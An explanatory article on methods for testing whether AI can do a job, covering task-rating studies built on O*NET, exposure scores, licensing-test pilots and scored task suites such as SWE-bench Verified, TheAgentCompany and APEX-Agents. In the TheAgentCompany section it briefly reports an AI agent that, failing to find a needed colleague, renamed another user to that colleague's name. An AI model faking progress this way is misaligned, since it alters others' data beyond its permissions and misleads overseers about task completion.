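# How to test whether an AI system can do a job: task suites and expert judgement

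## What it means to say that an AI can do a job

A test of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do a job compares the system's work with the work that people do for pay. Economists use such tests to estimate how AI will affect employment, AI companies use them to measure their products, and forecasters need them to decide whether a prediction has come true. The systems tested are now mostly large language models, which are programs that have learned from very large collections of text to write prose and computer code, and that can operate other software when connected to it. Two careful tests of the same model can give opposite answers because their designers set out to test different claims.

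People use the claim "AI can do an accountant's job" to mean different things. Some mean that AI can do most of an accountant's tasks, such as reconciling bank statements and drafting tax returns, while others mean that it can do all of them, including phoning a client whose records make no sense. A partner in an accounting firm might take the claim to mean that the firm could give the system the job, including its deadlines and liability, and stop supervising it. A labour economist might take it to mean that firms have already replaced accountants with AI.

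A system that can do all of a job's tasks can also do most of them, but otherwise some of these claims can be true while others are false, in almost any combination. A system might complete every listed task it is given and still fail in the job, because no list includes noticing that something needs doing. It might be fit for the job but go unused, since the law may require a licensed person's signature. Firms might also replace accountants with a system that does only half their tasks, by dropping some of the other tasks and giving the rest to the remaining staff.

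Much of the confusion comes from treating tasks and jobs as the same thing. A task is a bounded piece of work with a stated product, such as a completed tax return. A job is a set of tasks that one person holds over time, plus the work of choosing among them, coordinating with other people and answering for the results. A system must do much more than score well on tasks to be a drop-in replacement, meaning one that could take over someone's post without anyone reorganising the work around it.

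A system that usually gets each step of a job right can still make a mistake most times it does the whole job. Suppose that closing a company's books each month takes 20 steps, that a system gets each step right 95% of the time, that its mistakes are independent and that nobody checks its work. The chance of a month with no mistakes is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%. At 99% per step, it rises to about 82%. These figures are only a rough guide, because real mistakes tend to cluster and accounting procedures include cross-checks that catch some of them.

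### The choices a test has to fix

To settle the claim about accountants, we first need an operationalisation, which is a rule for deciding which observations would settle it. The obvious place to start is choosing the tasks. David Dorsey, writing for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes several ways to describe an occupation: by its tasks and activities, by the abilities of the people who do it, or by the questions on its entrance exams.

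Exams are convenient because they come with an answer key. But Ernest Davis, also writing for the OECD, warns that their scores can mislead when the candidate is a machine, because examiners developed them to tell people apart or to judge a person's fitness for a role. *Toward Better AI Milestones*, an essay on how to define tests of AI progress, gives the example of a program that can pass the bar exam on memorised material but lacks the memory and dependable reasoning that legal practice requires. Similarly, examiners of human accountants don't need to check whether a candidate can remember last week's conversation with a client, because nearly every human candidate can.

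Even with an agreed list of tasks, someone has to decide how to weight them. If AI can do eight of an accountant's ten tasks, but those eight take up only 30% of the working week, then it can do 80% of the job by number of tasks and 30% by time. The rating rule in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) divides each task into subtasks and weights them by the time they take.

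Whether an AI can do a job also depends on the human standard it is held to. A small firm may want a system as good as a typical hire, while a company in a tax dispute wants one as good as the best specialist it can find. A system could be good enough for the small firm and useless to the company in the dispute. Instead of guessing, testers can use a human baseline, which is the measured performance or working time of people on the same tasks, but they still have to decide which people to measure. Quality also has several dimensions. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asks whether AI would count as "human-level" if it replaced every hairdresser while giving a slightly worse but far cheaper haircut. If the answer is no, AI could take over a whole occupation without reaching the human standard.

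The haircut puzzle is partly about price, and how to account for price is a separate decision. AI Impacts also asks about a machine that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year. The technology would be remarkable, but no accounting firm would buy it. Time also matters, since a correct tax return is of little use after the filing deadline.

It is easy to leave out how often the system must succeed, particularly when claiming that AI has done something for the first time. *Toward Better AI Milestones* gives the example of Racter, a program that had a book in print in 1984, mainly because readers were curious about a computer author. A single success may be due to luck or novelty. Even a success rate is not enough to judge whether an AI can do an accountant's job, because a misspelt supplier's name and a missed tax liability each count as one error.

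The tools and context that an AI system is given can determine its test result. *Self-Building Benchmarks* (del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler, 2025), a paper on designing practical exams for AI, separates the materials a task needs (text, data, images) from the tools (spreadsheets, email, web search). A human tax preparer has both, and usually last year's file as well, so a model that gets only a typed question is taking a different test. What a model gets depends on the scaffold, which is the software around it that provides tools, memory and repeated steps. It also depends on elicitation, which is the effort testers put into getting a system's best performance through prompts, tools, time and budget.

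Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler point out that testers cannot observe a capability directly and must infer it from performance. A poor score may therefore mean that the model cannot do the work, or that the testers did not give it a fair chance. If a model scores well only after weeks of expert preparation, an ordinary firm might not get the same work out of it.

People perhaps misunderstand each other most about how much supervision an AI can have and still count as doing a job. Requiring no supervision would be odd, since human accountants have supervisors too. For decisions about customers, *Toward Better AI Milestones* sensibly suggests that the AI should face no more oversight than human employees do. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* counts a subtask as completed by the AI if a person gives the output a brief quality check, but not if a person must substantially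 revise a draft.

Whether the rule allows a brief human check can reverse the verdict. Suppose a system prepares 100 tax returns and makes one small mistake in each of ten. A senior accountant spends five minutes on every return, finds all ten mistakes and corrects each by changing a single figure. Under a rule that allows a brief check, the system has done the job. Without the accountant, ten clients would file incorrect returns. Few firms would keep an employee with that record, and the system would fail under a rule that requires it to work unsupervised.

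Someone also has to judge whether the work is acceptable. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* defines an acceptable professional standard as output that would satisfy a supervisor, a client or a regulatory body. In accounting, these three can disagree. A client may be happy with a low tax bill that the tax authority later rejects.

### Ability and deployment

An AI system's ability is what it could do under stated conditions, while its deployment is what organisations use it for. Evidence about either is weak evidence about the other.

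Whether employers have replaced people with AI is an unreliable measure of whether AI can do those people's jobs. *Toward Better AI Milestones* concludes that displacement will often lag behind ability, because regulation and ordinary friction slow adoption. Displacement can also come too early, when an overconfident employer installs a system that is not ready. Jobs also change as AI takes over parts of them. If software takes over routine bookkeeping, accountants spend their time on whatever remains, and employers rewrite the job description to match. A tester who samples tasks from the new job may find that AI can do little of it, although AI has taken over much of the old one.

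Forecasters meet this problem when they write milestones, which are defined levels of ability or automation whose arrival people can date. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra's milestones for automation are a recent example. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition settles the range of tasks, the quality, the cost and the amount of human help, but it concerns only ability. Some respondents answered a version that emphasised employment, but that question was also about when machines *could be built* to do any occupation's work, not when employers would buy them.

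### Counting jobs: Nilsson's test and OpenAI's definition

For decades the best-known test of machine intelligence was the Turing test, which had nothing to do with employment. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950. A machine passes if a human judge who converses with it in writing cannot tell it from a person. One weakness is that the test rewards imitation. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* reports that programs in the Loebner Prize, a competition that ran the Turing test, needed to simulate human typing errors to fool the judges.

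In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed an "employment test" in its place. According to the central passage, reproduced in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, AI programs must be able to do the jobs humans ordinarily do, and progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson took his examples from America's Job Bank. *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008) puts that list at more than 1,500 jobs. His sample included financial examiner, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper, and marriage and family counselor. He expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs, and replied by asking what else they thought "human-level" meant, since humans do all of them.

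The proposal replaced a vague adjective with something that could be counted, and it caught on among researchers who wanted a practical target. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) cited it as a pragmatic goal for their field. They also quoted Nilsson's view that the way to reach it was to build general systems that can learn any of thousands of jobs, as a person can, rather than a special-purpose machine for each.

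The fraction of jobs an AI can do depends on whether the count is of job titles or workers. Counting titles gives geographers the same weight as retail salespeople, who are far more numerous. "Acceptably" doesn't specify which human standard the AI must meet, how often it must meet it, or who judges.

*Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes a different criticism of measures of this kind, which is that they divide a job into tasks, treat the occupation as replaceable once the automatable share passes a somewhat arbitrary threshold, and overlook unpaid work and the unnoticed contributions that every job contains. The point about thresholds seems to fit later task-rating studies better than Nilsson, who wrote of performing whole jobs. An employer who judged the machine on the job would soon notice if the overlooked work wasn't being done, but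 a tester working from a written list of tasks could miss it.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, also built its goal around paid work. Its 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition leaves nearly as much open as Nilsson's did. To test a system against it, one would have to decide whether "most" refers to hours, wages or occupations, which would give different totals. One would also have to decide whether physical work counts and which humans the system must outperform.

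| Choice | Nilsson's employment test | *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* | OpenAI's charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks | A fraction of the jobs people ordinarily do | Every task | "Most economically valuable work" |
| Human standard | "Acceptably" | Better than human workers | Better than "humans" |
| Supervision | Open | Unaided | "Highly autonomous" |
| Success rate | Open | Open | Open |
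| Cost and time | Open | Cheaper than human workers; time open | Open |
| Tools and context | Open | Open | Open |
| Who decides | Open | Open | Open |

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he believed the model met the bar for AGI. Days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to the Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Both positions are compatible with OpenAI's charter, which doesn't name anyone to decide between them.

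A 2023 contract between OpenAI and Microsoft had already tied AGI to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit, according to *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026), a critical newsletter article that relies on press reports. Profit is easier to audit than "most economically valuable work", but it doesn't measure how many jobs a system can do. A system could earn $100 billion by doing one lucrative job, and a system that did nearly every job might never earn that much if competitors drove prices down.

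### Task suites and expert judgement

There are two main ways to test such claims. In the first, testers assemble a task suite, a fixed set of tasks that an AI system attempts under stated conditions, and use scripted scoring, in which a program decides whether each attempt passes. For software, the program runs the code and checks what it does. For a tax return, it compares the figure in each box with an answer key. Scripted scoring is easy to repeat and treats every system alike, but it can check only what someone specified in advance. It cannot check whether the letter that goes with the return would make sense to a worried client. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* adds that when developers know a published test set, they end up tuning their models to it, at least indirectly.

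The other kind of test relies on expert judgement, in which someone qualified in the work decides whether a result, or a whole system, is good enough. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of occupational tasks, professionals compare AI work with a human's. An experienced accountant can see that a tax return is unwise even when its arithmetic is correct. But experts are slow and expensive, and two of them may disagree about the same piece of work.

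Many methods mix the two. Experts may write a checklist that a program applies, or hand the marking to an AI judge, a language model that grades another system's work. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler go further by having a language model write the exam questions, the answer key and the program that scores the submissions. The scoring is scripted, but a model instead of a human examiner decides what a competent tax preparer should be able to do.

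## Rating the tasks in a job description

The easiest way to estimate how much of a job AI can do is to work from the job description. Researchers take a list of the job's tasks, have people or a language model judge what AI could do with each one, and combine the judgements into a score. No AI system has to attempt the tasks, so one study can cover nearly every occupation in a country.

### O\*NET and the basic procedure

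Most of these studies start from O\*NET, a US government database of about 1,000 occupations. Each entry has a list of tasks, along with ratings of the skills, knowledge and abilities the work requires. A lawyer's tasks, for example, include representing clients in court and interpreting laws for businesses. People who hold the job, or experts on it, rate the tasks for importance, relevance and frequency. O\*NET's *What's New?* reports that the August 2026 release has data from these raters for 912 occupations. The task file has 18,796 entries, according to O\*NET's guide to it, *Task Statements*. A task is "core" to its occupation if it scores at least 67% on relevance and 3.0 on importance, and "supplemental" otherwise.

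The database also groups similar tasks into about 2,000 work activities. Rating activities instead of tasks saves a lot of effort, but it blurs differences between jobs. For example, the activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier, who hands over money in person, and an online merchant, who does everything on a computer.

Economists used O\*NET this way before chatbots existed. *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025) lists studies that used it to estimate how many jobs employers could move abroad or people could do from home. Whatever the question, each task gets a rating and a weight, the weights add up to one, and the job's score is the sum of each rating multiplied by its weight. Results differ between studies mostly because researchers ask raters different questions and choose weights differently.

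### Labelling whole occupations

The best-known estimate, from Frey and Osborne (2013) in *The Future of Employment*, rated whole occupations rather than their tasks and put about 47% of US employment at risk from computerisation. According to Osborne's slides on the work, the researchers first labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then fitted a statistical model relating those labels to nine O\*NET ratings, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, which represented abilities that computers lacked. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable.

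In a review of this literature, the research group Epoch AI explains that "high risk" meant a probability above 70%, so the 47% is the share of workers in occupations above that threshold. Frey and Osborne asked whether automating an occupation was technically possible, which is different from forecasting that 47% of jobs would disappear.

In *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence*, the American Action Forum, a US think tank, noted that the model's predictions sometimes contradicted the labels it was trained on. For example, the researchers had labelled restaurant servers as not automatable, but the model gave them a 94% chance of automation. Such a prediction can be right and the label wrong, but only outside evidence could settle which was wrong here. Frey and Osborne had kept only the occupations whose labels they were highly confident about, hoping to reduce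 bias. The think tank objects that this just selects the jobs on which everyone agrees. I see no answer to that objection, since experts who share a mistake will be confident about it too.

Other economists objected to treating an occupation as one unit. Computers have transformed secretaries' work without eliminating the job. According to Epoch AI's review, the high-risk share fell to 9% across OECD countries when Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn used a survey of what individual workers do. The two figures cover different countries, but most of the gap seems to come from the unit of analysis. Rating a whole occupation gives everyone with that job title the same rating, including those who spend their days on tasks a computer can't do.

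### Asking experts about tasks

Duckworth, Graham and Osborne (2019), in *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence*, surveyed 156 experts in machine learning, robotics and related fields. The researchers again chose 70 occupations, but asked about the five most important tasks in each, and collected 4,599 ratings, or about 13 per task. Experts rated how far existing technology could automate each task, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (completely). A 3 meant that technology could do most of the task but still needed a human.

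The experts reported an average confidence of about 68% in their answers. To combine ratings of the same task, the researchers used a method that gives more weight to experts who agree with the others more often. This reduces the influence of careless raters, but it can also reduce the influence of an expert who is right when most colleagues are wrong.

A model used these ratings to estimate scores for all 2,067 work activities in the database, based on the skills, knowledge and abilities associated with each. The average was 2.65, slightly towards the automatable end. The model came within half a point of the experts' combined score only about 64% of the time. Guessing the average for every activity would have been that close about 57% of the time, so knowing which skills an activity requires helped surprisingly little in predicting the experts' ratings.

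Some scores look odd. Sewing clothes got a perfect 4.00, while teaching online courses got 1.07. The model gave a low score to processing customer payments, which computers were already doing. Of all the skills in the database, a need for programming was one of the strongest signs that an activity was not automatable. Most respondents had backgrounds in computing or robotics, and Duckworth and colleagues remarked that either these respondents' own work was relatively safe from automation or they had misjudged it.

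### Exposure: halving the time

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, asked whether access to a large language model would let a worker of average expertise finish a task in half the time or less, with no loss of quality. They counted quality as equal if the person receiving the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Their question is narrower than "Could technology automate this?", which leaves a rater to decide how much help, money and quality to assume.

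A job's exposure is the share of its tasks that AI could speed up or perform, as judged from the task descriptions. In this study, raters gave each task one of three main labels:

- **E0**: a language model would not halve the time.
- **E1**: a language model alone, used through something like ChatGPT, would halve it.
- **E2**: the model alone would not, but software that someone could build on top of it would.

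The researchers then computed three scores for each occupation:

- α = share of E1 tasks
- β = share of E1 tasks + 0.5 × share of E2 tasks
- ζ = share of E1 tasks + share of E2 tasks

A job with ten equally weighted tasks, of which three are E1, four are E2 and three are E0, has an exposure of 0.3 under α, 0.5 under β (0.3 plus half of 0.4) and 0.7 under ζ. The scores differ only because each measure gives a different weight to E2 tasks, which depend on software that may not exist yet. The half weight in β is a rough allowance for the cost of building that software.

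The weights on the tasks also affect α. For many of their results, Eloundou and colleagues gave core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. If the three E1 tasks in our example are supplemental and the other seven are core, α falls from 0.3 to 3/17, or about 0.18. If the three E1 tasks are core and the other seven are supplemental, α rises to 6/13, or about 0.46.

The results depended heavily on the choice of formula. Human raters' scores, averaged over occupations, were 0.14 for α, 0.30 for β and 0.46 for ζ. Under β, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. The 2024 version of *GPTs are GPTs*, published in *Science*, reports that language models with simple interfaces could affect over half the tasks in about 1.8% of jobs, and that this share rises to just over 46% with current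 and likely future software.

None of this means that AI could replace the worker. Eloundou and colleagues say that exposure does not distinguish between helping workers and displacing them. For example, GPT-4, then a new OpenAI model, was also used as a rater, and it marked every task of accountants and auditors as E1 or E2. That amounts to a judgement that good enough software could halve the time each task takes. An accountant would still have to do the remaining work.

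Human raters and GPT-4 agreed on 81% of tasks when judging whether a model alone would halve the time needed, a label called E1. But the human raters marked only 15% of tasks as E1 and GPT-4 marked 14%, so random labels at those rates would agree about 75% of the time, mostly on tasks that neither had marked. The correlation between their ratings was only 0.22. On the broader question of whether a model or added software would help, they agreed on 82% of tasks, where random labels would have given about 50%, and the correlation was 0.65. The raters largely agreed about which tasks AI might eventually help with, but they agreed little more than chance would produce about which ones a chatbot could already speed up.

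Even the better figure should be discounted, because the researchers had adjusted GPT-4's instructions to bring its answers closer to the human labels. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, since the human raters were the researchers themselves and contractors experienced in reviewing model outputs, not people from the occupations. The two sets of ratings diverged considerably at the extremes. Humans found 15 occupations in which every task was exposed under ζ, while GPT-4 found 86.

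Ratings like these also go out of date quickly. Raters had to imagine a model that could take in about 2,000 words of context and knew nothing of the past year unless someone supplied it, and they had to count internet search as added software. Ordinary chatbots now search the internet, so some E2 tasks would be E1 today. In 2019, Duckworth and colleagues found programming to be a strong sign that work was safe from automation, but four years later Eloundou and colleagues found it strongly associated with exposure. The researchers asked different questions, but a reader who used the 2019 scores to choose a career would have been badly misled about what AI would soon be good at.

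### Judging AI on licensing tests

One-line task descriptions are vague, so the OECD tried giving experts practical tasks from German and US tests that certify workers. Kalamova's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* describes two pilots from 2022. In July, 12 computer scientists judged 13 tasks from six occupations, including nursing, cosmetology and metalwork. They rated their confidence that AI or robots could carry out each task, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25, and then discussed the results as a group.

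Average confidence that AI could do a task ranged from 10% to 92% across the 13 tasks. The experts' individual averages over the same tasks ranged from 30% to 73%. If answers of 75% or more count as yes and answers of 25% or less as no, at least seven of the 12 experts gave the same answer on nine tasks. These majorities thought AI could do four of the tasks and could not do the other five. Kalamova calls this full consensus, which overstates the agreement, since seven out of 12 is a bare majority. The remaining four tasks had no majority either way.

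Longer descriptions mostly got lower ratings. Experts had 19% confidence that a machine could give a customer a chemical wave, which had a long description, and 35% that it could do a manicure, which had a short one. A manicure may be easier, as Kalamova acknowledges, but some experts were clearly guessing at missing details. One task was to make a 3D computer model of a part, with no indication of whether the part was a cup or a car. If raters judge tasks to be easier when they know less about them, this is a serious problem for O\*NET studies, where most descriptions are a single sentence.

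For the September pilot, the OECD provided videos and asked experts to rate specific capabilities, such as language understanding and dexterity, against what the task required of a human. This mostly made things worse. The experts found the categories vague and could not tell what "human-level" meant on the scale. They also disagreed about whether to imagine a general-purpose humanoid robot or a machine designed for one task. The OECD decided to look for other uses for the occupational tasks.

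A few months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the experts said in follow-up meetings that it had closed some of the gaps they had identified. Their ratings had gone out of date even though they were specialists and had discussed them carefully.

### A task list for AI research

O\*NET covers the whole economy, which makes it too coarse for some occupations. This matters especially for AI research, because many forecasters think automating it would greatly speed up AI progress. The closest occupation in the database is probably "Computer and Information Research Scientists". Its first task is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI researcher does.

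Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) proposes a more detailed list. It divides the work of a leading AI company into six categories that follow the research cycle, and breaks those into over sixty tasks. The category "Run", for example, includes watching training runs for problems, keeping large computer clusters healthy, and keeping the systems that serve users stable. The researchers split a task in two whenever they thought AI would automate its parts at very different times. They also tried to separate decisions that depend on research taste, such as whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about how soon AI will make them well.

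They then rated how far current AI automates each task:

| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Not used |
| 1 | Marginal: occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing |
| 2 | Assists: speeds up parts, while a human drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction |
| 4 | Leads: does most of the task from a general request, while a human supervises and approves |
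| 5 | Autonomous: does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

This scale rates who does the work, so it addresses whether AI can take over more directly than exposure does. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since published an index of how much of its own research Claude leads. Epoch AI's ratings are only the researchers' own opinions, which they describe as quite subjective.

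Averaging such ratings would lose much of the information in them. A job with half its tasks rated 5 and half rated 0 averages 2.5, as does a job with half rated 2 and half rated 3. A company could hand over half of the first job to an AI system today, but people would still be directing or doing every task in the second.

Epoch AI also worries that the list describes how *humans* do research. An AI may not need to write a memo summarising its results if it can share them with other AIs in another way. Future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like current research, and then the whole list would measure the wrong thing.

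### From tasks back to the job

Even if the ratings are perfect and AI can do 90% of a job, there are several reasons not to conclude that the job is nearly gone.

O\*NET's ratings of importance and frequency don't measure how many hours a task takes, so an exposure score of 0.9 could correspond to almost any share of the working week.

Even if the 90% is a share of working time, the remaining 10% limits the gain. If AI made 36 hours of a 40-hour week's work instant, four hours would remain, so the worker could do the job at most ten times as fast. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. With *p* at 0.9 and *s* at 2, the threshold in the exposure studies, the job gets only about 1.8 times as fast.

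This argument shouldn't be used to reassure workers, though it sometimes is. If each accountant could do ten times as much and clients wanted no more accounting than before, firms would need a tenth as many accountants. The limit also assumes that the last 10% of the work has to be done. A firm could remove that bottleneck without automating it, for example by deciding that its clients don't need phone calls.

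Reliability is a separate problem because exposure scores add tasks up, but when each task depends on the one before, the chances of success have to be multiplied together. A system that got each of 20 accounting steps right 95% of the time had only a 36% chance of a month with no mistakes. For a 90% chance, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time. The experts in the OECD's pilots raised the same worry about robots, which may perform each movement well but build up small errors over a sequence.

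Those figures assume independent failures. If a system's failures all fell on the same difficult cases, it could complete the whole chain up to 95% of the time. A reviewer who caught and corrected four out of five mistakes between steps would raise the effective rate from 95% to 99% per step. The completion rate for a real job depends on how its tasks connect and who checks them, which a list of separate tasks doesn't show.

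The list may also be missing tasks. Eloundou and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can break an occupation down entirely into tasks, and that the lists may systematically omit things a competent worker has to do. They say their analysis would be largely invalid if the breakdown misrepresents how people work. It is hard to know how much is missing because the people who write the lists can only include what they or the workers notice. The OECD's experts pointed to dealing with people, which they considered critical in nursing and cosmetology no matter how good a machine's technique was.

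As AI takes over parts of a job, the job changes, and so does its exposure score. If an accountant's new task list leaves out the bookkeeping that software now does, her measured exposure could fall from 50% to zero without AI getting any worse.

Technology can also eliminate a task without performing it. Manning's *Predicting AI's Impact on Work* gives the example of the digital camera, which made darkroom work unnecessary. An expert asked in 1980 whether a computer could do the tasks in a darkroom might have correctly said no and still drawn the wrong conclusion about the job.

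### What the ratings are good for

Manning, an AI governance researcher who helped create the exposure scores, accepts most of these limits. He argues that the ratings give up accuracy to cover more jobs, and that more accurate methods are too narrow to replace them. In a typical experiment, researchers give an AI tool to randomly chosen workers and compare them with the rest. One found that professionals finished writing tasks in 40% less time, and another found that programmers finished a coding task in about 56% less. These results are measured rather than guessed, but each covers a small set of tasks. Running enough experiments to compare hundreds of occupations would be very expensive, whereas rating existing descriptions requires no new data about the jobs.

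The breadth of these ratings has revealed some patterns that a few experiments could not. Recent exposure studies consistently find that higher-paid work in the US is more exposed. Manning notes that industries with more AI adoption also pay higher wages on average, which is consistent with this, although an industry average doesn't show which workers use AI. These findings don't establish whether exposure predicts employment.

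However, Epoch AI's review compared the scores that different methods gave to the same occupations and found "remarkably little agreement". Some disagreement is legitimate, since a study of industrial robots and a study of chatbots should rank roofers and translators differently. But Manning concedes that the conflicts mean at least some estimates are substantially wrong. I would use the ratings to choose which broad kinds of work to examine more closely, but not to decide whether AI can do a particular job.

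Manning suggests improving on them by having AI systems attempt the tasks. To find out whether AI can write professional emails, a tester would ask it for a polite rejection, a scheduling message and a workshop invitation, and grade the results. Someone would have to turn a vague task description from a database into specific assignments and find a reliable way to grade them.

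## Task suites scored by a program or a checklist

Testers who build a task suite follow Manning's suggestion and grade the work that AI systems produce. The resulting measurement can only be as good as the tasks and the grading rule, and testers spend most of their effort writing them.

### Building a suite

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests AI systems on 175 office tasks in an imaginary software company. One task is to complete a section of a US tax form used to claim credit for research spending.

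To choose tasks, the researchers looked in O\*NET for occupations with many workers and high pay, excluded physical work, and chose a software company because it would cover several of the remaining occupations. They then drew up tasks from O\*NET's lists, their own experience and suggestions from language models.

For the tax form, the AI is told where to find the company's accounts, the wage records and the official guidance, and to ask the finance director about anything ambiguous. The test environment is a computer with a browser and a command line, plus working copies of the company's internal websites for files, code, project planning and chat. A language model plays the finance director and the other colleagues. Testers can reset the websites, so every AI starts from the same position.

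The scoring program awards five points if all 16 answers on the form are correct, and three if the AI asked the right director about the two ambiguous ones.

Testers often also time people on the same tasks, which shows whether the tasks are possible and how hard they are. Xu and colleagues lacked the resources for this, so their results can't be used to tell whether an AI did better or worse than an employee would. Finally, testers choose a scaffold, set limits on steps or spending, and run each task, ideally several times.

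Building TheAgentCompany took 20 people about 3,000 hours, or 17 hours per task.

### From a bug report to a verdict

SWE-bench avoids much of that labour by reusing work programmers have already done. On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, users report problems and volunteers submit fixes, often with tests to show they work. SWE-bench gives an AI the report and the code as it stood before the fix, then runs the volunteer's tests on whatever the AI writes. In 2024 OpenAI had 1,699 of these tasks reviewed, each by three software engineers, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

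One of the 500 concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user complained that it ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The user gave a three-line example and asked for the diagram to show "a : String".

The AI receives this complaint and the code, but not the tests. It has to find the relevant part of pyreverse, change it and submit the change, known as a patch. The scoring program then runs the tests that failed before the original fix and the tests that already passed before it. The patch must pass all of them.

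The AI's patch can fail even if it makes the diagram show "a : String", as the user asked. The programmer who fixed the bug put part of the solution in a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests load that function by name. The bug report doesn't mention the name. If the AI chose a different one, the test file stops with an error before checking any diagrams, and the program records a failure. This example comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), an audit of its own suite.

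Even a sound set of tests would cover only a small part of a programmer's job. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that reviewers estimated an engineer who knew the code could finish 39% of the tasks within 15 minutes and another 52% within an hour. They estimated that only three tasks would take more than four hours. Nearly half the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django. A high score is good evidence that an AI can fix small, clearly described bugs in well-known Python software, but not that the project's maintainers would accept its code.

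### Partial credit and AI judges

A pass-or-fail rule treats an AI that almost finished a long task like one that never started. TheAgentCompany therefore divides each task into checkpoints worth points, and calculates:

partial score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the AI earned every point, otherwise 0)

In one task, worth eight points, the AI must move unfinished work to the next planning period, notify the people responsible, measure how much of the code the company's tests cover, and write a report. An AI that handles the first two parts and half of the third earns four points. Its partial score is 0.25, half of 4/8, because an AI gets the other half of the credit only if it finishes the whole task.

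The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and averaged a partial score of 39.3%. These figures imply that it earned only about a quarter of the points on the tasks it didn't complete, so most of those weren't close to complete. Models did better at programming than at administrative and financial tasks, which most people would find easier. One AI couldn't find the colleague it needed to question, so it changed another user's name to that colleague's.

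Checkpoints work well for grading actions, but banking and legal work mostly produces analysis. In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) graded analysis using a checklist and an AI judge. They work at Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce data for AI developers. Teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers spent five to ten days acting out client projects, with one expert playing the client, and produced the emails, spreadsheets and drafts typical of such projects. Experts then used 33 of these projects to write 480 tasks, each with a checklist of one to ten true-or-false criteria. An AI must meet every criterion to pass a task.

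The judge agreed with human experts on 98.5% of 747 criteria. Its error rate per task could be higher, because it wrongly failed about 2% of the criteria that an answer had met. If those errors were independent, a correct answer with four criteria would fail about 7% of the time. But the judge made no mistakes on the experts' own model answers, so its errors probably occur on borderline work.

Each model attempted every task eight times. GPT-5.2 passed on 23.0% of its attempts. It passed at least once on 40.0% of the tasks, but all eight times on only 11.0%. A bank that checks the work and can ask again might care about the 40%, while one that sends the answer straight to a client should care about the 11%.

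| | SWE-bench Verified | TheAgentCompany | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 fixes to Python software | 175 tasks in a simulated software firm | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law |
| Who or what decides | Software tests | Mostly programs, with an AI judge in 51 tasks | AI judge with a checklist |
| Human working time | Mostly under an hour (estimated) | Not measured | 1.37 hours (measured on 96 tasks) |
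| Early best score | 33.2% (GPT-4o) | 24.0% (older scaffold) | 24.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Later best score | 80.9% (February 2026) | 30.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 82.4% (Gemini 4 Argon) |

The rise in the last column is real, but its size is uncertain. The best score on APEX-Agents was 30% in February 2026, according to *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). Mercor later reported 49.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but in July its *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* announced a new leader at 43.5%, so the test or its settings had presumably changed. Mercor released a revised version in September. The 82.4% score, from Mercor's *APEX newsletter*, has a margin of error of 4.3 points, which is wider than 480 tasks should produce, so it probably comes from a smaller set. TheAgentCompany's later score is from a 2025 model, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

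### What a fixed rule buys

Once a suite exists, using it takes little money or expert time. Running Gemini 2.5 Pro on TheAgentCompany cost about $4 per task, or roughly $735 for all 175. Vidgen and colleagues needed about 125,000 separate judgements to score eight models, which would have taken human experts over 2,000 hours at a minute each.

Low cost also makes it easy to compare new models under the same conditions. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed a run of the current models that used the same small scaffold for each, because the results, unusually, did not come from the companies selling the models.

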